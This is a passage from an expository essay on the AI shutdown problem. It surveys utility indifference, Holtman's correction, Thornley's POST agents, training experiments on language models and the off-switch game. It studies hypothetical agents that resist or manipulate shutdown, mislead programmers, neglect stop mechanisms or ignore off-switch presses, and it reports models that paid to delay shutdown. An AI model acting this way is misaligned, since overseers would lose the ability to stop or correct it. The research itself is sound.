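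1. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to cause a press.
4. The agent builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Even with penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button, an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers has a reason to look for ways of doing so that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues want a design in which the agent never has that reason.

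### Why a fixed payoff fails

Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 100 if nobody presses the button, and shutting down after a press is worth a fixed amount c. There is an even chance of a press. By misleading the programmers, the agent can cut that chance to one in ten, but the effort reduces the value of its work to 99. The two options are worth

- Leave the programmers alone: 0.5 · 100 + 0.5c = 50 + 0.5c
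- Mislead them: 0.9 · 99 + 0.1c = 89.1 + 0.1c.

The agent misleads them if c is below 97.75. Now suppose it can instead use the same effort to raise the chance of a press to nine in ten. Doing so is worth 0.1 · 99 + 0.9c = 9.9 + 0.9c, which is better than leaving them alone if c is above 100.25.

Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. An agent will give up some utility to make a button press less likely, if it can, when the utility from shutdown is low enough. It will do the same to make a press more likely when that utility is high enough. The second case may be more dangerous, since an agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

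In this example, any c between 97.75 and 100.25 works. But if manipulation costs only 0.01, the range shrinks to roughly 99.98 to 100.003. The designers would have to know almost exactly what the agent's future work is worth, and that value can change after they set the payoff. For example, an agent that unexpectedly receives money then has more to lose from shutdown.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows the same balance in a simulated car factory. A perfectly informed agent earns 2 for each petrol car it builds until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, it should build electric cars. The agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. It lobbies for a later press when electric cars built after the press earn 1.5 or less, and for an earlier one when they earn 2.5 or more. When they earn exactly 2, the same as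 petrol cars, it does not lobby.

### Disbelief without false beliefs

If the agent can't affect whether an event occurs, a simpler method is to give it a fixed payoff, of any size, when the event occurs. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event "unriggable" if its probability doesn't depend on the agent's policy. They use "effective disbelief" to mean acting as though an event could not happen, whatever probability the agent's model gives it.

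Let Z be an unriggable event with probability z < 1. For each policy π, let V(π) be the expected reward given that Z does not occur. An agent that treats Z as impossible chooses the policy with the highest V(π).

Now take an agent with accurate beliefs, and change its reward to a constant c whenever Z occurs. Its expected reward is

z · c + (1 − z) · V(π).

Since z and c are the same for every policy, the best policy is again the one with the highest V(π). The two agents therefore behave alike. If Z is a coin landing heads, both will bet on tails at any odds, one because it is sure of winning and the other because it doesn't care what happens if it loses.

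This is the ambiguity Baccelli found in null events, where we can't tell from an agent's choices whether it is sure there will be no alarm or doesn't care what happens after one. The ambiguity is useful here because designers can make the agent act as if it believed there would be no alarm, while keeping its model of the world accurate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a robot at a concert that is supposed to give wristbands only to people old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses 1 each time it asks to see someone's ID, and 1 for each wristband error that a human inspector catches. But the inspector checks only one person in a hundred, so the robot gives everyone a wristband to serve more drinks.

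The remedy is to give the robot a reward of zero for everyone the inspector doesn't check, so that it acts as though the inspector checks everybody. Suppose a customer looks under age, and such impressions are right two times in three. Giving this customer a wristband has a 2/3 chance of losing 1 and a 1/3 chance of leading to a drink worth 1, so its expected value is −1/3. Refusing is worth 0, because if the customer turns out to be an adult, the penalty for refusing and the value of the later drink cancel out, so the robot refuses. The method works because the robot has no influence over whom the inspector checks.

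### What changes when the agent can influence a press

An agent may well be able to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button, in which case the probability z depends on the policy. The agent with a constant reward for shutdown then has a reason to raise or lower z, as it did with the fixed payoff, while the agent that treats shutdown as impossible does not. However, the second agent can raise V(π) by choosing which futures end in shutdown.

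Soares and colleagues examine a design that turns out to produce the second kind of agent. It uses utility indifference, which means adjusting an agent's utility so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing an event. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. After a press, it receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N given no press, a] − E[U_S given a press, a].

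The first term compensates the agent for the work it will miss, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutdown. Once the button is pressed, the agent can no longer change f(a), so its best option is to maximise U_S by shutting down.

Before that, its expected utility if nobody presses is simply E[U_N given no press, a]. If someone does press, it is

E[U_S given a press, a] + f(a) = E[U_N given no press, a].

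Both cases have the same value, so the overall value equals it too, whatever the chance of a press. The agent therefore chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. It won't give up any normal utility just to make a press more or less likely.

This certainty is a problem if the agent can tie the button to something else. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-10-million chance of winning 1,000,000. Its ordinary value is

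−1 + 1,000,000/10,000,000 = −0.9,

so the agent should not buy it. But suppose the agent can also build a device that presses its shutdown button if the ticket loses, and nobody else will press the button. If there is no press, the ticket must have won. The value of buying the ticket and building the device is therefore 1,000,000 − 1 = 999,999.

The agent buys the ticket even though it will almost certainly lose and shut down, because the correction gives it an average utility of 999,999 in that case too. This removes the losing futures from the calculation without improving the odds of winning.

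Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5, but building an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails raises the apparent value to 10. The agent also has a reason to dismantle any arm that would press the button on heads. If its programmers tend to shut it down when it is doing very well by its own flawed standards, it has a reason to change the programmers.

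Another problem arises when an action makes a press certain, because "no press" then has probability zero and the first term of the correction is 0/0. Holtman found this when he put a version of the design into his simulated car factory, where the agent can often foresee with certainty that a press is about to happen. He had the simulator replace the undefined value with zero, but the agent went back to lobbying, and no other constant would have restored the balance.

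### Armstrong's random event

The earliest version of utility indifference avoids both the lottery problem and the division by zero. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) makes the agent indifferent to the result of a random event, such as a quantum measurement, instead of to the button press. Suppose the button works unless the measurement has an unusual result, which happens one time in a million. We adjust the agent's utility in futures where the button works so that, on average, they have the same utility as futures with an identical prior history where it fails. The agent then plans as though the button will not work.

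The histories are the same until the measurement, so a losing ticket is a losing ticket in both. If the ticket loses and the device presses the button, the agent acts as though the button will fail and the agent will keep working, having wasted 1 on the ticket. The ticket's value is again −0.9.

The repair works only if the agent cannot influence the measurement. If the agent could make the button fail only when its ticket wins, the lottery trick would work again. Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement partly because the probabilities of its outcomes should stay fixed. If the agent discovered that the button was certain to work, it would have to compare real futures with impossible ones, and the calculation would again give 0/0.

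But this agent will still make terrible bets. Suppose it makes sure that someone presses the button, then bets 100 to win 1,000 that the measurement will fail. It values the bet at 1,000, although the real expected value is almost −100. Anyone with ordinary beliefs would gladly take the other side. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that Armstrong's version avoids one fault in theirs but still makes an agent act on incorrect beliefs and accept bad gambles.

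### Indifference conflicts with sensible betting

Changing the correction term can't remove every problem of this kind. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that two attractive conditions conflict:

- *Weak indifference.* If one action has higher expected utility than another given shutdown, and also given no shutdown, the agent prefers it.
- *Sane pure bets.* If two actions lead to the same probability of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.

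The proof describes bets on a war, but the same numbers can be used for shutdown. Suppose an agent can look safe, with a 0.1 chance of shutdown, or look dangerous, with a 0.9 chance. It can also bet on or against its own shutdown, with a fee of 0.1 for backing the more likely outcome. The stakes affect something the agent cares about whether or not it is running, such as the number of paperclips next year.

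| | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Chance of shutdown | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look safe, bet on shutdown | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Look safe, bet against it | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Look dangerous, bet against it | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Look dangerous, bet on shutdown | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Under sane betting, the agent prefers the second row to the first. Under weak indifference, it prefers the third to the second, because the third is better by 0.1 in both cases. It also prefers the fourth to the third under sane betting and the first to the fourth under weak indifference, so its preferences form a circle. One can build a similar case for any utility function that assigns different values to at least two outcomes.

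An ordinary expected-utility agent breaks the circle by violating weak indifference. It prefers the second row to the third, which amounts to giving up 0.1 to make shutdown less likely. The agent from the 2015 design violates sane betting. It looks only at the column for no shutdown, so it picks the third row and gets an expected 0.1 instead of 0.8. It would even accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if someone does.

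A reader commenting on the proof questions whether we should want sane pure bets. The reader imagines an AI that can either develop a treatment to raise human intelligence through careful trials, or release a virus that does so sooner and also makes people love the AI. The chance of shutdown is close to zero either way, with the virus because nobody would want to shut the AI down any more. If the two chances are equal, the condition favours the virus. This is a good reason not to insist on the condition in every case, but it doesn't justify the paperclip bet, in which the agent gains nothing its designers wanted.

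### No reason to keep the off switch working

Bad bets waste resources, but neglecting the shutdown mechanism seems more serious because it defeats the purpose of the design. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery. Making the machinery stop on command would lower normal utility by 0.001. If someone pressed the button and the machinery kept running, U_S would fall by 1,000,000.

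The agent leaves out the stop command. This lowers what it expects from U_S after a press by 1,000,000, but the correction subtracts that expectation and so rises by 1,000,000. The correction also rises by the 0.001 that the agent saves, so the agent gains 0.001 even if someone presses the button. If someone does press it, the agent will shut down as instructed, but the machinery will keep running. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the saving and however large the damage.

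This agent would give up its shutdown equipment for very little, just as the office worker would sell the key to the fire exit for very little. A lower-ranked distribution would again help only if the agent could keep the equipment without sacrificing anything. The fault comes from the fifth condition, if we take it to mean that the agent must act exactly like a U_N-maximiser until someone presses the button. Such an agent can't meet the fourth condition, which requires it to accept some loss to keep shutdown possible.

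### Obeying a request that never comes

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, distinguish two kinds of obedience that differ when a shutdown request has probability zero. An agent is obedient "on distribution" if there is no chance that someone asks it to shut down and it keeps running. An agent can meet this condition by making sure nobody ever asks. Full obedience requires the agent to shut down if we set the request by hand (an intervention in Pearl's sense), even if the request would otherwise have had probability zero.

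Carey and Everitt add two further conditions. The person must be vigilant, asking for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse. The agent must be cautious, so that shutting it down does no net harm. An agent that wasn't cautious could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. They prove that a policy meeting all three conditions leaves the person, on average, no worse off than at a chosen neutral level.

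Utility indifference guarantees only the weaker kind of obedience, and only under strong assumptions. One is that every instruction has positive probability under every policy, so that the correction is defined. Another is that the agent can still obey after any first action it might consider best. This second assumption fails for the machinery without a stop command.

Carey and Everitt get a stronger result for causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent maximises

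E[U_N given do(no request)] + E[U_S given do(request)],

where "do" marks an intervention of this kind. In the lottery case, setting the button to "not pressed" overrides the device and reveals nothing about the ticket, so the ticket is worth −0.9. In the machinery case, the second term includes the loss of 1,000,000, so the agent pays 0.001 for the stop command. Both terms are defined even if a request has probability zero. Under further assumptions about vigilance and caution, causal indifference gives full obedience as long as some obedient policy exists.

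This design still gives the agent no reason to tell people what they need to know to decide whether to shut it down. It also doesn't make the agent bet sensibly, because the formula gives equal weight to the cases with and without a shutdown request, even if the real chance of a request is one in a thousand. If U_S ignores money, the agent will bet against a request at any odds, since its losses would not count. If U_S values money as much as U_N does, the agent will treat an even-money bet on a request as fair.

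Carey and Everitt also propose making obedience, vigilance and caution strict constraints on whatever else the agent maximises. This works by construction if some policy meets the constraints. But checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what is good for the person. If designers could specify that exactly, they would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

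### Holtman's correction

Holtman instead starts the comparison at the moment of the press, without going back a step and assuming that there was no press. His correction is the reward the agent could expect from that moment if it kept its normal goal, minus the reward it could expect under the new goal. The calculation therefore still counts a lost gamble as lost, and none of its terms requires conditioning on an event of probability zero.

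In Holtman's simulations, this agent doesn't lobby, however much influence lobbying would have. He also tests a gamble that doubles one step's output if it succeeds. If it fails, the step produces nothing and an arm presses the button. The agent with the 2015 correction gambles even when the chance of success is 30 per cent. With Holtman's correction, the agent refuses whenever the chance is below one half.

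The agent still plans as though its goal will never change. In one run, it stops production for a whole step to improve its petrol line, although it can foresee that people will press the button at the end of that step and that the improvement will never produce a car. This fails the condition on sane pure bets, because the investment doesn't affect when people press the button and only reduces output.

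Holtman adds a penalty to stop the agent from neglecting what it needs after a press. The penalty is 10,000 and applies whenever an agent with the new goal could no longer achieve a minimum amount. It applies equally before a press and in the imagined future without one, so it gives the agent no reason to change when the press happens. In one simulation, a fault will disable electric-car production later on, and preventing it means building one fewer petrol car. The agent prevents the fault only if the penalty applies. The penalty also makes the agent build a second assembly line that it can stop, when it would otherwise be indifferent between that line and one it can't stop.

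The penalty covers only what the new goal measures. In Holtman's example, the new goal counts finished petrol cars, so the agent could still build a production line for petrol engines that cannot be stopped. He expects advanced agents to have an incentive to control their subordinates anyway. That may be true, but it is not part of the proof.

Some other weaknesses remain:

- If building the arm costs nothing, the agent may build it before taking a gamble that is worth taking anyway. Holtman's answer is to make interference with the button expensive. For example, the agent could need a steady supply of signed permission messages, which people stop sending when they want to "press" the button.
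- The agent may agree to delete the correction itself. In the simulation, it did so when an outsider offered six free petrol cars.
- The correction subtracts what the agent could earn under the new goal, so the agent gains if that figure falls. In some simulated worlds, it builds a device that would sabotage electric-car production only for an agent running the new goal alone. The real agent runs a combined goal and never triggers the device, but the calculation counts the loss. Holtman's revised correction removes this incentive.

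Holtman argues that his design meets all five of the 2015 conditions if these precautions are in place and the world doesn't force changes to the agent's goals. He also reports a later finding that an agent that satisfies the conditions can still have other reasons to lobby.

### Recent proposals

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to modify any goal, and claims that the modified goal meets the first, second, third and fifth conditions, and the fourth with an extension. Nayebi, however, proves that no single reward function can meet all five across a broad class of environments if the agent simply maximises its discounted total reward. In these environments, one action shuts the agent down with no further reward, and another permanently replaces its rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any normal reward. This result is part of his argument for using several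 ranked goals.

Benavoli and colleagues rank compliance first. They treat shutdown as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task, so designers don't have to work out what the interrupted task was worth.

Others question whether an agent should be indifferent to shutdown at all. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent not cause shutdown requests, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley kept in his statement of the problem. If an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe, it may be good for the agent to encourage people to stop it. The paper also requires suitable behaviour only in specified circumstances, since we may want different responses to shutdown in different situations.

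Vincent Conitzer goes further in a 2026 proposal, discussed in *The Law of Stop* (2026), to make being switched off an agent's primary goal. If such an agent can't easily reach the switch, it may gain by frightening people into using it, a danger that Soares and colleagues' second theorem describes. Given the difficulties with corrigibility, *The Law of Stop* concludes that regulators should rely on permissions that limit in advance what a system can do, and on external controls that work without its cooperation.

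## Shutdown proposals that need every relevant outcome to have positive probability

An agent has a reason to resist shutdown if it prefers to run for longer. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference about when shutdown comes. A different approach leaves agents unsure what people want, so that they can treat an instruction to stop as evidence of what people want. Thornley's proposal depends on the agent giving more than zero probability to the times at which shutdown might come, while the other approach depends on it doing so for the preferences people actually have.

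### Preferences only between lives of the same length

A trajectory is one possible life of an agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley counts an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random.

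Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips. If shutdown comes after one step either way, the agent always picks five paperclips over three. But if it can have five paperclips and shutdown after one step, or ten and shutdown after two, it picks at random. It would still pick at random if the second option offered a million paperclips. An indifferent agent would choose whichever option was improved, so this agent isn't indifferent. The two options are unranked, like the carmaker's two moonshots. The proposal therefore avoids the theorems of Soares and colleagues about causing and preventing button presses, which assume that the agent can compare any two options.

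Real agents are rarely sure when shutdown will come, so they choose between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley classifies pairs of lotteries by the lengths to which they give positive probability. Take four lotteries:

| | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

- A and B are *same-length*, because they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths.
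- A and C are *part-shared-length*, because they have some but not all of their lengths in common.
- A and D are *different-length*, because they have no length in common.

The size of the probabilities doesn't matter as long as they are positive. If B gave length 2 a chance of one in a trillion, A and B would still be same-length. If that chance fell to zero, B would be the same as C, and A and B would be part-shared-length.

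Thornley assumes POST and three further conditions that he expects competent agents to satisfy, and derives that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. The agent may therefore strictly prefer one option to another when some length has a one-in-a-trillion chance, but lose that preference when the chance is zero.

### Allowing or resisting shutdown

In Thornley's main example, the paperclip agent knows that people want to shut it down. Resisting costs one paperclip at the first step but makes a second step much more likely:

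| | Total if shutdown comes after one step | Total if it comes after two | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

For either lifespan, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting it. Resisting has the higher expected number of paperclips only because it makes the longer lifespan more likely. An agent that maximises expected paperclips therefore resists, while Thornley's agent allows shutdown because it doesn't prefer longer lifespans.

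This verdict rests on a principle called Neutrality. Under Neutrality, the agent always chooses lottery X over lottery Y if the two are same-length, X is at least as good as Y given each possible length, and X is better given at least one. So the agent never gives anything up to move probability from one length to another.

To derive Neutrality, Thornley adds a condition that he illustrates with ice cream. A shop is giving you a free ice cream and will spin a wheel to choose the flavour. For a dollar, the seller will bias the wheel towards any flavour you name. If you have no preference among the flavours, it would be odd to pay.

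In general, suppose X gives lotteries X₁, X₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and Y gives lotteries Y₁, Y₂, … with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, where every probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If the agent has no preference among the Xᵢ, finds each Xᵢ at least as good as the corresponding Yᵢ, and prefers some Xᵢ to the corresponding Yᵢ, then it prefers X to Y.

Let Xᵢ be X given length i, and Yᵢ be Y given length i. The Xᵢ all have different lengths, so the agent has no preference among them, and Neutrality follows. The wording of the condition is one reason the proof needs positive probabilities. A second is that if Y gives length i probability zero, the ratio formula leaves Yᵢ undefined, so there is nothing to compare with Xᵢ.

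Neutrality implies that an agent allows shutdown if we add two assumptions. The first is that the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and picks at random among the rest. The second is that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a same-length way of allowing it that is at least as good given each length and better given some length. Thornley thinks the second assumption is almost always true, because resistance takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use to pursue its goals.

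### When an option rules out a length

Suppose the agent becomes certain that resisting will work. Resist now gives length 2 probability 1, while Allow still gives both lengths positive probability. The pair is part-shared-length, so the agent has no preference and chooses at random, even if resisting means it can never make any paperclips. If it resists half the time, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of allowing shutdown on ten such occasions in a row.

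Thornley agrees that this would be a bad result, but argues that competent agents will never face such a choice. Suppose an agent takes an action after which it gives some length zero probability. If it updates by conditionalisation, it will never again give that length positive probability. Even if it heard God's voice announce that length, it would not believe the announcement. If God then offered a bet in which the agent would lose everything if the announcement was true and win nothing otherwise, the agent might accept. Thornley concludes that a competent agent gives every length positive probability whatever it does.

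This is the argument for regularity, applied only to lengths. The narrower requirement is much easier to satisfy because lengths are whole numbers of steps. An agent can give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so Hájek's counting argument doesn't apply. It also seems reasonable to expect a capable agent to give some probability to a power cut or a faulty switch.

However, the argument assumes that an agent can recover from a surprise only through the ratio formula. The formalisms described in earlier sections provide other ways to recover, though Thornley's paper doesn't raise this objection. For example, if an agent was certain that it would be off by noon but finds itself still running at one o'clock, a Popper function can still give it sensible new beliefs. Thornley cites arguments that anyone who doesn't conditionalise will accept bets that guarantee a loss, or will have less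 accurate beliefs. These arguments don't rule out the Popper agent, because it conditionalises in the usual way whenever its evidence had positive probability.

The bet doesn't rule out every agent that gives a relevant outcome probability zero. An agent with a ranked list of probability distributions would refuse the bet because a later distribution breaks the tie, but it would still risk the farm to gain a penny.

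Thornley's argument is more convincing about warnings. An engineer's warning that had positive probability beforehand can't raise an outcome's probability from zero, even for an agent with a Popper function. An agent that could never learn from such warnings would be seriously impaired. So a competent agent has good reason to avoid assigning zeros, but it may still assign some.

An agent with such zeros may handle surprises well and still choose at random between allowing and resisting. One could try to fix this by counting a length as possible if any distribution on the agent's list gives it positive probability. Suppose the agent's first distribution gives probability one to resistance working, and its second gives probability one to resistance failing. Allow and Resist would then count as same-length, and Allow would again be better given each length, so the agent would allow shutdown.

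In most of the earlier examples, a lower-ranked distribution stopped affecting choices as soon as a penny was at stake. That wouldn't happen here, since Neutrality ignores how probable each length is. But the repair requires extending the ice-cream condition to lower-ranked or infinitesimal probabilities. It also requires the trained agent to classify its options in this way, which POST doesn't ensure.

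### How neutral agents plan

Neutrality doesn't settle choices in which one option is better given an early shutdown and another is better given a late one. Thornley therefore derives a stronger principle, which he calls Neutrality+. Write uᵢ(Xᵢ) for the utility of X given length i. Among same-length lotteries with finitely many lengths, the agent maximises

u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + u₃(X₃) + …

The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in this sum. Designers can still make some lengths count for more by rescaling the utility functions, but the weights don't depend on what the agent does. The agent therefore behaves as if it could not affect when shutdown comes, though its actual beliefs can be accurate. Thornley sees this as an advantage over utility indifference, which makes an agent plan as though shutdown won't come.

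This way of planning can be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares about its user's bank balance can work or steal:

| | Total if shutdown comes early | Total if it comes late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 0.01 | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 0.99 | $3 |

Stealing is better by a dollar given either length, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to care about the law.

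*Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares this reasoning to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail for non-payment, you would rather have kept the money. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which paying someone to protect your car makes a smashed windscreen less likely. He answers that you should pay because you prefer an intact car and ten dollars less to a smashed windscreen, whereas his agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one. This shows that the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards, but it doesn't help a user who wanted the $100.

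Neutral agents will also sometimes resist shutdown, even if every length has positive probability. A paperclip agent might build a factory on top of its off switch just because that was the best site. Thornley proposes having several switches to address this.

The case is harder if the agent would take successful resistance as a sign that it is powerful, and would then expect ten paperclips instead of two. Given length 2, Resist is now worth 10 and Allow is worth 3, so Neutrality doesn't apply. With equal scales, Neutrality+ favours Resist by 10 to 4. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power. Such an attempt would almost certainly fail.

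The agent can also use shutdown to manage what it learns, much like the agent with the lottery ticket in the previous section. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent's last working step will earn $3 or nothing, and it will probably be shut down before that step if the result is good. It can build a robot that will resist shutdown only after a good result. This raises the average value of the longer life from $2.50 to about $3.33 and leaves the shorter one at $2. The agent builds the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents, paid whether its life is longer or shorter. Thornley expects such precommitments usually to be too expensive, or else cheap and easy for people to notice.

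### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a way to train agents to satisfy POST. The agents move around a small grid and collect coins. In the main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

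The agent plays many runs in the same grid and can't tell them apart. Each time it chooses a length, the reward for choosing that length again falls. Specifically, the researchers multiply the reward in run i by

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k),

where n is how often the agent has already chosen that length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen two long runs gets a factor of 0.9 for a third long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The researchers also divide the value of each coin by the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The best policy is to choose the length at random, then collect as much as possible in the time available.

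The researchers scored agents on two measures. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality here is how random the choice of length is, from 0 for a fixed choice to 1 for an even split. Ten agents trained with the new reward averaged 0.90 for usefulness and 0.99 for neutrality. Ten ordinary agents averaged 0.94 and 0.20. In another grid, where the researchers didn't adjust for the coins' values, neutrality stayed above 0.5 (a split of about 89 to 11) even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other.

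Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks with two standard algorithms and tested them on new grids. Their agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and collected 0.74 of the available coins, while ordinary agents scored 0 for neutrality and collected 0.67 and 0.64 of the coins. The researchers suspect that random choices kept their agents from memorising the training grids. The coin figures count only the coins available in a run of the chosen length, so they leave out what an agent loses by choosing a short run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that this loss has no upper limit, since the longer run could contain any number of extra coins.

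An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two trained language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offers two short options and two long ones, with one good and one bad option of each length. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, both trained models split their choices almost evenly between the good short option and the good long one.

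The researchers then gave the models 500 prompts of a kind they had not seen in training. In each, the model could make it more likely that shutdown would happen later. Doing so raised its expected score but lowered its score given each length, as Resist does in Thornley's example.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Llama, average probability of paying | 0.42 | 0.23 |
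| Qwen, share of prompts where paying is the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% |
| Llama, share of prompts where paying is the likeliest choice | 53% | 0% |

This is good evidence that the training generalises in the direction Thornley predicted, since the models were never trained on such lotteries. But a neutral agent would never pay, so a model that pays with probability 0.3 is still far from neutral. Llama also learned something cruder than Neutrality, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score given each length. Qwen behaved as the theory predicts in the control tests, though its preferences were weak. In an earlier experiment that Cullen and colleagues describe, a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer 91 per cent of the time before training and 47 per cent after.

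The argument about competence creates a difficulty for this training method. Each training option fixes a single length and so gives every other length probability zero. Random choice between the options shows a lack of preference between different-length lotteries only if the agent is certain of the stated lengths. According to Thornley, a competent agent never is. It would give every length some probability under both options, which would make them same-length lotteries. Neutrality+ usually requires a definite choice between such lotteries. The training therefore relies on the agent accepting zero probabilities, which the argument about deployment assumes it won't do. This may be manageable if agents learn POST early and keep it as they become more capable, but the experiments so far don't test that.

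### The off-switch game

Thornley's agents can have the wrong goals and still allow shutdown in most cases. Another approach gives a robot the goal of satisfying a person's preferences but leaves it uncertain what those preferences are. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

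Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows what they want and chooses accordingly, they allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6.

In general, if u is the value of the action, deferring is worth the expected value of max(u, 0). This is at least the value of acting or switching off without asking, and it is strictly higher if the robot gives positive probability both to the action being good and to its being bad.

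### A prior without the true preferences

The advantage of deferring disappears if the robot is certain that the action is good. Ryan Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that a programming error could cause this, by leaving people's true preferences out of the robot's prior or its reward model. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game.)

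In a simple case with the same payoffs, the action is really worth −10, but the robot's prior gives probability 1 to its being worth 10. If the robot thinks the person never errs, it expects 10 from either acting or deferring, so it has no reason to prefer deferring. If it thinks the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten, it expects only 0.9 · 10 = 9 from deferring, so it acts without asking.

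Pressing the off switch won't change its mind. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is bad, given a press, is

(0 · 0.9) / (0 · 0.9 + 1 · 0.1) = 0.

The robot concludes that the person has made a mistake. If it can ignore the button press, it expects that carrying on will benefit the person.

Repeated presses would eventually make the robot obey if its prior were small but positive, but not if it were zero. Suppose the robot starts with a 1 per cent chance that the action is bad. Each press multiplies the odds by nine, provided that the person's mistakes are independent. The odds go from 1:99 to 9:99, then 81:99, then 729:99, so the robot ignores the first two presses and obeys the third.

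Programmers could respond by giving every possible set of preferences some probability. There may be too many exact preferences for each to have positive probability, as Hájek's argument shows, but giving positive probability to every small range of them is enough here. However, the programmers first have to describe the possibilities. If the robot's model contains only speed and fuel costs, the robot can't give any probability to the hypothesis that someone cares about noise. And even a positive prior may be too small to change the robot's behaviour soon enough, as the example shows.

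*Revisiting the shutdown problem* is more optimistic. It argues that an urgent request to stop is good evidence that something terrible will happen otherwise, and that an agent that cares about people should respond to it. On this view, anyone who expects agents to ignore such requests must explain why the agents would be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Carey's example describes one way an agent could be confused, but doesn't establish how likely that is. Sven Neth adds another reason for doubt in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), arguing that an agent may not defer if it doesn't value learning or isn't certain to learn what people actually prefer.

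Thornley and colleagues object that this approach requires an agent that aims to maximise the user's utility, so it seems to require solving the wider problem of giving AI systems the right goals. Carey recommended looking for systems that obey under weaker assumptions. For instance, their obedience might depend on one small, verified component instead of the whole prior and reward function. Carey and Everitt later took a similar approach, proposing constraints that put obedience ahead of the agent's other goals.

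A ranked list of distributions helps only if the robot thinks the person is infallible. Suppose it does, and the action is worth 10 under its first distribution and −10 under its second. Acting scores (10, −10) and deferring scores (10, 0), so the robot defers. If the person presses the switch, the robot discards the first distribution, which gave a press probability zero, and obeys.

But if the robot thinks the person errs one time in ten, deferring scores (9, −1) and acting still scores (10, −10), so the robot acts without asking. A press won't make it switch to the second distribution either, because the first already gives a mistaken press a probability of one in ten.

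## What learning leaves open about situations that never occurred

In the off-switch game, a designer writes down the robot's probabilities, but most AI systems get their behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the system to earn more reward in the situations it encounters. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Two policies that give the same action in every situation that occurs in training earn the same reward, so the reward gives the algorithm no basis for choosing between them. They can still give opposite actions in a situation that never occurs in training.

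### The locked door

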